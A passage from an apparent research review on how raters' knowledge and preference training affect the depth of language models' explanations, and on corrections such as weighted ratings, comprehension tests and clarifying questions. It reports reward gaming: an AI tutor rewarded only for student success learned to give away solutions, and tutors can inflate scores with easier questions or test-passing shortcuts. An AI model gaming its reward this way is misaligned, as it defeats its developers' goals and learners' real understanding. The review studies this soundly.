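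A company can also set the depth after training, through the system prompt, the instructions it puts before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a line Anthropic added in September 2026, which limits Claude's explanations to an outline unless the user asks for more depth. Any measurement of Claude's default depth in the app would reflect both this line and training. The system prompt is the easiest cause to isolate, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and a researcher can compare the same model's answers with and without them.

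Length bias would probably work in the opposite direction, and might hide the effect of experts who prefer fewer steps. If raters or reward models score longer answers higher regardless of content, training should produce fuller explanations, or at least more padding. The short default answers in ELI-Why don't suggest a strong length bias, but naming a reader in the prompt may itself have led the models to write more in the tailored versions.

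### Before and after preference training

Comparing the same model before and after training on preference data can separate the effect of that stage from the effects of earlier ones. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, though they studied how models check understanding, not how deeply they explain. The two are related because a model that asks what the reader knows has less need for a default depth.

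The researchers took conversations in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for charitable donations, and had a model write the next turn for the supporter, teacher or persuader. They counted three ways of establishing what the other person knows or means: asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the person has said. On average, GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than human ones to contain any of these. In the English lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their turns and the model in 0.6 per cent.

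To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it on the emotional support conversations. Training on demonstrations had no clear effect on how well the model's checks matched where people made them. Direct preference optimisation then made the match worse as training went on, for all three kinds of check (correlations with training time from −0.70 to −0.89). In the preference data, 13.8 per cent of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of rejected ones.

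Among the checks, follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent of turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent, and requests for clarification stayed below 1 per cent. The correlations come from ten successive checkpoints of a single training run, so they are weak evidence of how another run would turn out. Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models after preference training on human feedback. In these models, the checks became 7 per cent rarer on average after one training method and 12 per cent rarer after another, and their match with human checks fell by about 40 per cent.

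These results suggest that preference training can make a model assume more about the person it is answering. They don't show that raters' knowledge is responsible. The preferences for the Mistral run were synthetic, so no human rater's knowledge of a subject was directly involved. Shaikh and colleagues instead propose that people who compare single replies tend to favour an immediate answer over a question, because the benefit of a question appears only in a later turn that the rater never sees. Raters could have that preference whether they know a little or a lot about the subject.

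In the same study, when the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to ask more questions and show more empathy, follow-up questions rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of its turns, compared with 27.9 per cent for humans. This change was much larger than the one preference training produced in Mistral.

### Changing only what raters know

To test whether raters' knowledge affects the depth a model chooses by default, researchers would have to vary that knowledge, keep everything else the same and train models on the resulting choices. Jha compared the choices of experts and crowd workers but did not train a model on those choices, while Shaikh and colleagues trained models without varying what the raters knew.

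Teaching raters would be better than recruiting experts, because physicists and school-leavers also differ in age, taste and reading habits. Researchers could recruit 200 people with little knowledge of science and randomly assign half of them to study a chapter on each topic before rating. The 2012 experiment on statistics created its "experts" in a similar way. Everyone would compare the same pairs of answers with the same instructions. Some pairs should differ by only one step, such as whether the answer about ice mentions that water expands when it freezes.

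The researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. They would need several runs per group, because training varies by chance. They would also split one group in half and train on each half separately, to see how much the models differ without any difference in the raters' knowledge. The models would answer new questions without a system prompt or any hint about the reader. The researchers would count skipped steps and undefined terms, and test how well beginners and better-informed readers understood the answers.

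If the models trained on the taught raters' choices skipped more steps, and beginners understood their answers less well, raters' knowledge would have caused the difference. If the models explained things in equal depth, there would be at least two possible reasons. Earlier training might fix the depth too firmly for these ratings to change it, or one chapter might be too little to produce the blind spots of someone who has worked in a field for years. Adding a group of recruited specialists would help to distinguish these, but it would also reintroduce differences between raters other than their knowledge.

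A cheaper trial could use existing data. MultiPref records the choices of experts and crowd workers separately, so researchers could train one reward model on each group's choices and compare how the two models score the two answers about ice. The groups differ in more than knowledge, so the comparison could not establish the cause of any difference in scores, but it would show whether the groups disagree consistently enough for a reward model to learn the difference.

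## Ways to make the ratings answer to the reader

Developers can act before that experiment is run. Choosing raters who know what the readers know, or testing what readers have learned, would improve the data even if raters' knowledge explained only part of how deep a model's explanations go by default. The possible corrections apply at different stages between a rater's judgement and a trained model's answer, and each leaves some faults in place.

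Take the question "How do aeroplane wings produce lift?" and three answers to it:

> A. The top of a wing is curved, so air has further to go over it than under it. The air on top has to speed up to meet the air below again, and faster air has lower pressure, which sucks the wing upwards.

> B. A wing meets the air at a slight tilt and turns it downwards. To do that, the wing has to push down on the air, and the air pushes back up on the wing.

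> C. The sharp rear edge of the wing fixes the circulation around it, and lift is proportional to that circulation.

Answer A is false because nothing forces the two streams of air to meet again behind the wing, and the air on top gets there first. B and C are true, but C is no use to someone who doesn't know what circulation means here.

### Separate judges for truth and clarity

The most direct correction is to hire raters who know about as much as the readers do. These raters would reject C, but many would probably like A, which is tidy and easy to picture. It therefore makes sense to have engineers mark any answer that states something false and beginners choose the clearest of the rest. The support for this split is mostly reasoning, including Coyne's advice to have suitable raters judge each separable quality.

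False answers should drop out before the beginners' ratings count, because adding the two verdicts together can let a false answer win. Suppose beginners give A, which is false, 9 out of 10 for clarity and B, which is true, 7. If a true answer earns one extra point, A still wins by 9 to 8.

The engineers need a narrow question. If the developer asks whether B is a good account of lift, they may want to add the pressure differences around the wing, much as the computer scientists who edited summaries put back "computational lexicon". They are less likely to do so if asked only whether any statement in B is false.

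Raters chosen to match the readers' knowledge stop matching it as they learn from the explanations they rate. A beginner who has compared a dozen explanations of lift knows a good deal about it, and reading one explanation may make the next easier to follow. Each rater should therefore judge each topic only once, with the answers in random order, so the developer needs a steady supply of new people or new topics.

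### Recording who rates and who reads

A developer who can't replace the raters can tell them who the reader is, preferably by listing what the reader does and doesn't know. For example, telling raters that the reader knows what pressure is but has never heard of circulation is enough to rule out C. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, details about the asker raised agreement only a little, but most of those details did not concern knowledge.

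The developer can also record what each rater knows, for example with a short quiz on the topic, and keep each rater's choices instead of only the majority choice. In the penicillin example, 80 per cent of the raters were pharmacists and 80 per cent of the readers were patients, so the developer could give each choice by a patient a weight of 4 and each choice by a pharmacist a weight of 1/4. The reward model would then learn the same scores as if the readers had done the rating, and would score the full explanation higher.

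Weighting makes the results less precise, because most of the total weight now falls on a few patients. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 comparisons weighted like this give about as much precision as 310 unweighted ones. Weighting can't help if the pool contains no patients.

A rater's record may show more than a quiz, which covers only what its author thought to ask. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each judgement. After removing most of the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier could tell which of the four had written a single judgement and explanation 57.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Given the average of 50 by the same person, it was right 96.4 per cent of the time. People apparently have stable habits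 that are hard to see in any one judgement. A written explanation contains far more information than a choice between two answers, so preference data might need longer records. A developer that also wanted to keep its raters matched would have to collect many judgements from each person on many different topics.

### Adding the rater to the reward model

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a summary of the rater, which the system works out from the rater's own choices.

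1. The developer collects several comparisons from each rater and keeps them together.
2. A network called the encoder takes a few of one rater's comparisons and turns them into *z*, a short list of numbers that summarises the rater's preferences. Because a few choices leave room for doubt, the encoder produces a probability distribution, *q*(*z* | choices), instead of a single value.
3. The reward model takes *z* as an extra input and returns *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*). The chance that this rater prefers *y* to *y*′ is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*, *z*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′, *z*)).
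4. Training adjusts both networks to make the following as large as possible, on average over raters:
   ln P(the rater's choice | *z*) − KL(*q*(*z* | choices) ‖ *p*(*z*)).
   The first term rewards correct predictions. The second is the same measure of distance as in the training of the language model, and it keeps the summaries close to a fixed distribution *p*(*z*).
5. The developer trains a model to earn high scores for many different values of *z*, and gives it the value that fits the current user.

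Nothing in training specifies what the encoder's *z* should represent. With enough engineers and beginners among the raters, *z* might separate those two groups, but it might equally separate people who like lists from people who don't.

The system needs each new user to make a few choices, which Poddar and colleagues compare to answering a survey of two to eight questions from a fixed set. In their simulated robot tasks, the system performed as well with half as many comparisons when the most informative ones were selected.

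Their language experiments tested the reward model with simulated raters but did not train a language model to use it. One type of rater chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept mainly the pairs on which the two disagreed. A standard reward model can do little better than guess on such pairs, and it predicted 49.8 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 74.8 per cent for the new method. With four types of rater, the figures were 53.5 and 61.5 per cent. The new method still did better when a quarter of a new user's survey answers were wrong, but not when half were.

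The larger problem for explanations is that the method learns what people like. A beginner who prefers answer A in the survey will get more explanations like it, so someone still has to check that they are true. A single *z* per person may also be too coarse, because an engineer who understands lift may know nothing about bonds.

A developer who has recorded raters' quiz results can skip the encoder and feed the results directly to the reward model, which could then learn separate scores for patients and pharmacists. If the system doesn't know who is asking, the developer can average the two scores, weighting each by that group's share of the readers. This gives the readers' true average only if both groups choose about equally consistently. If patients' choices were more erratic, their preference would look weaker than it is.

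### Rewarding what readers can do afterwards

All the corrections so far rely on somebody's opinion of an explanation. The developer could instead test readers, for example by asking a beginner who has read one of the answers about lift, "Can an aeroplane fly upside down?" Answer B lets the reader work out that it can, if the pilot tilts the wing far enough to turn the air downwards. Answer A suggests that it can't, because the curved side would be underneath. The test can therefore identify the false explanation as well as the opaque one.

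Tests need many more people than ratings do. If 70 per cent of beginners answer correctly after reading B and 50 per cent after reading C, reliably detecting that difference takes about 90 readers each for B and C, and nobody should read both. A reward model can be trained without certainty about every pair, since it learns from patterns across many, but each test result is a noisy label. Researchers who train AI tutors for student success have so far used simulated students to avoid recruiting so many people.

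In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected replies from the original human tutor and three language models for each tutor turn in a set of mathematics tutoring conversations. For each reply, a student model predicted the probability that the student's next response would be correct, and GPT-4o scored the reply on a teaching rubric that included accuracy. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

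The predicted chance of a correct response rose to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's replies and 0.45 for the human tutors'. The trained model scored 9.37 out of 10 on the rubric, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. These figures show that training achieved its target, but not that students would learn more, because the same student model produced both the training scores and the final measurement. Two university students compared 50 sets of replies and also ranked the trained model's as the most likely to lead to a correct response, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06).

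One example suggests how the trained model raised its score. A student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on one half-dozen and asked for the total, and the student model predicted a 0.59 chance of a correct response. The trained model asked what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance was 0.84. Scarlatos and colleagues consider this good teaching because it breaks the problem into a manageable step. But a tutor can also make correct responses more likely just by asking easier questions.

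Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded success after a whole conversation. Their tutor, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, held eight conversations about each problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. The student then attempted the problem several times, and AI judges checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

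share of correct attempts − λ, if any judge objected,

and simply the share of correct attempts otherwise. Training made the replies from the better-rewarded conversations more likely. The researchers used 10,000 problems for training and another 500 for the test.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
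| Rewarded for success only (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor that was rewarded only for success learned to give away the solution. The penalty largely stopped this, and the student still improved about twice as much as with the untrained tutor. Some of that improvement may not be learning, because the student was tested on the same problem right after discussing it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a proper test would come later and require students to transfer what they had learned. They used only one student model and no real students.

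An explanation of lift can give the answer, since the reader asked for it. The corresponding shortcut would be to add "and that is why aeroplanes can fly upside down" to answer C, which would let readers pass the test without understanding anything new. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the test questions hidden from the model and change them often.

### Simulated beginners

A simulated reader is useful only if it fails to understand the same things a real reader would. Like an expert with the curse of knowledge, a capable model playing a beginner tends to use knowledge the beginner lacks, which *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the *competence paradox*. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) connects this problem to training models to be accurate and helpful.

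*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) measured the problem using reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11. Pupils in the main comparison group answered 68.7 per cent of the questions correctly. The study gave six language models the same texts and told them to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The models scored between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4.

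The researchers then limited the models' memory. In one version, a model wrote down at most four facts from a text and had to answer every question from those facts alone. In another, it looked for at most two facts for each question. The table shows how closely each method matched the pupils' average score and how well it predicted which questions they found hard.

| Who answered | Gap from the pupils' average | Correlation with question difficulty |
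|---|---|---|
| Another group of pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, told to act like a pupil | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| The same model with four facts per text | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| The same model with two facts per question | 23.8 points | 0.45 |

With four facts, the model got about as many questions right as the pupils, but not the same ones. Random guessing matched the difficulty of the questions better than the model did, presumably because a true-or-false question is easier to guess than one with several boxes to tick. For training on explanations, the pattern of difficulty matters more than the average, because a simulated beginner who fails at random would not show that C is harder to follow than B.

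The limit also applied to memory, not knowledge. A model that remembers only two facts from answer C still knows what circulation is. The paper makes the same point about its pupils, noting that the model can still draw on its general knowledge of language.

Some evidence suggests that models can ignore a single named idea. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) gave models eight concepts, told them to treat one as unknown, and asked trap questions about it. Some models failed, but stronger ones succeeded. A developer could therefore tell a model that the reader doesn't know the word "circulation" and ask whether C still makes sense. Somebody would first have to list what beginners don't know, which experts find hard. Research reviewed in *StudentSim* (2026) also found that simulated students make different kinds of mistakes from real ones, and teachers have found them too attentive and too sophisticated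 in their language.

### Asking what the reader knows

A model could ask "Have you studied any physics?" before it explains lift, instead of relying on a default. Raters who compare single replies tend to favour an immediate answer, so Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had raters answer the model's question and read its next reply before judging. The preferred response is the one that gives the most users what they wanted, and a direct answer wins a tie so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

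They tested the method on 1,960 short factual questions, most of them ambiguous, with simulated users who each wanted a particular answer. The table shows results for models based on Llama 3. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a model's answers matched the ones the users wanted.

| Model | Replies per question | F1, all questions | F1, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 24.8 | 19.2 |
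| Decides whether to ask | 1.57 | 29.1 | 25.1 |
| Always asks | 2 | 36.5 | 31.7 |

A model that always asked a question, but learned which questions to ask from a standard reward model, scored 30.9. So labelling questions by what followed them raised the score by almost six points without any extra replies.

Always asking a clarifying question doubles the number of replies, which would irritate anyone whose question was already clear. The model that could choose when to ask did so 57 times per 100 questions, but its choices were little better than random. In tests with Llama 2, they raised the F1 score by less than a point over asking at random equally often. They matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for random choices.

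The benefit of asking may be smaller with real people, because a reader who wants to know how wings work can't hint at the answer. The simulated user knew the correct answer, and although Zhang, Knox and Choi removed replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still hint at it. That might explain why asking also raised scores on questions with only one answer, from 31.2 to 42.9.

Their questions resolved what the user meant, such as which sport "football" refers to. A question about lift is already clear, but the asker's knowledge is uncertain. People usually know which sport they mean but may misjudge how much physics they know, so it is probably safer to ask whether they know a particular idea, such as why air has pressure, than to ask them to state their level of knowledge. A system could store the reply and reuse it, but only for related topics.

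A model can sometimes infer the same thing without asking. Someone who asks about "the Kutta condition", the technical name for what the rear edge does in answer C, can probably follow C. Follow-up questions also provide evidence, as they did when experts overestimated laypeople in Wittwer and colleagues' study. A developer could rate an explanation lower when users ask what a word in it means. A lack of follow-up questions is harder to interpret, because users may have either understood the explanation or given up.

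### Rubrics that name the reader

Raters can also receive criteria that specify the reader. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as containing 48,562 criteria, which an AI judge applies to models' answers. One of HealthBench's seven themes is whether an answer's complexity and terminology suit the user's expertise, and the conversations include both clinicians and members of the public. An answer can therefore lose marks for being too technical for a patient even if every sentence is true.

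This makes depth part of the score, but experts still set the standard. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and physicians created the rubrics. A physician who requires "plain language" has to decide what is plain to a patient, and one who lists the steps an answer must include can leave out a step that seems too obvious to mention. Any such mistake in the rubric will then affect how the AI judge grades every answer. Most of the conversations were also generated by AI, so they involved no patient who could say what he didn't understand.

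General criteria may add little, as with the checklist for the Dutch tax brochure. Criteria written for a particular question should work better. A rubric for a question about lift, for example, might require an answer to say that the wing pushes air downwards and to explain "circulation" if it uses the word. A judge can check both without imagining how a beginner would read the answer. To write such criteria, the developer could give draft answers to real beginners, note where the beginners go wrong, and then have engineers check that the criteria are accurate.

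### Costs and combinations

The corrections differ in who pays for them and when.

| Correction | Extra cost of collecting data | Extra cost when someone asks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judges for truth and clarity | Two groups of raters, with new beginners for each topic | None |
| Records of raters' knowledge | A short quiz for each rater | None |
| Reward model with the rater as an input | Several comparisons from each rater | A description of the reader, or a few comparisons |
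| Comprehension tests | Hidden test questions and many readers | None |
| Simulated beginners | Computing, and real beginners to check them against | None |
| Clarifying questions | Ratings of longer conversations | Up to one extra exchange |
| Rubrics for each question | Time from experts and beginners | None |

Several of these methods work better together. A reward model that takes the rater as an input needs records of who rated what, and the reader's answer to a clarifying question can supply information about who is reading. Neither helps unless the language model can change the depth of its explanations, and Joshi and colleagues found that answers for different levels of education overlapped a good deal. Any method that rewards what beginners like should also check that the explanations are true.

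Comprehension tests are too expensive for millions of comparisons, but a developer could use them to choose among the cheaper methods. For a few hundred pairs of explanations, real beginners would read one of the two and take a test. The developer would then see whether beginners' preferences, simulated beginners or rubric scores best predicted which explanation people understood better, and use that method for the remaining pairs. The developer would need to repeat the tests as the language model changed, because a method that predicts understanding well today may stop doing so once the model has been trained to score highly on it.

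A developer who can make only one change should probably record who gave each rating and how much that person knew about the topic. This takes a few quiz questions per rater, and nobody can reconstruct the information later.
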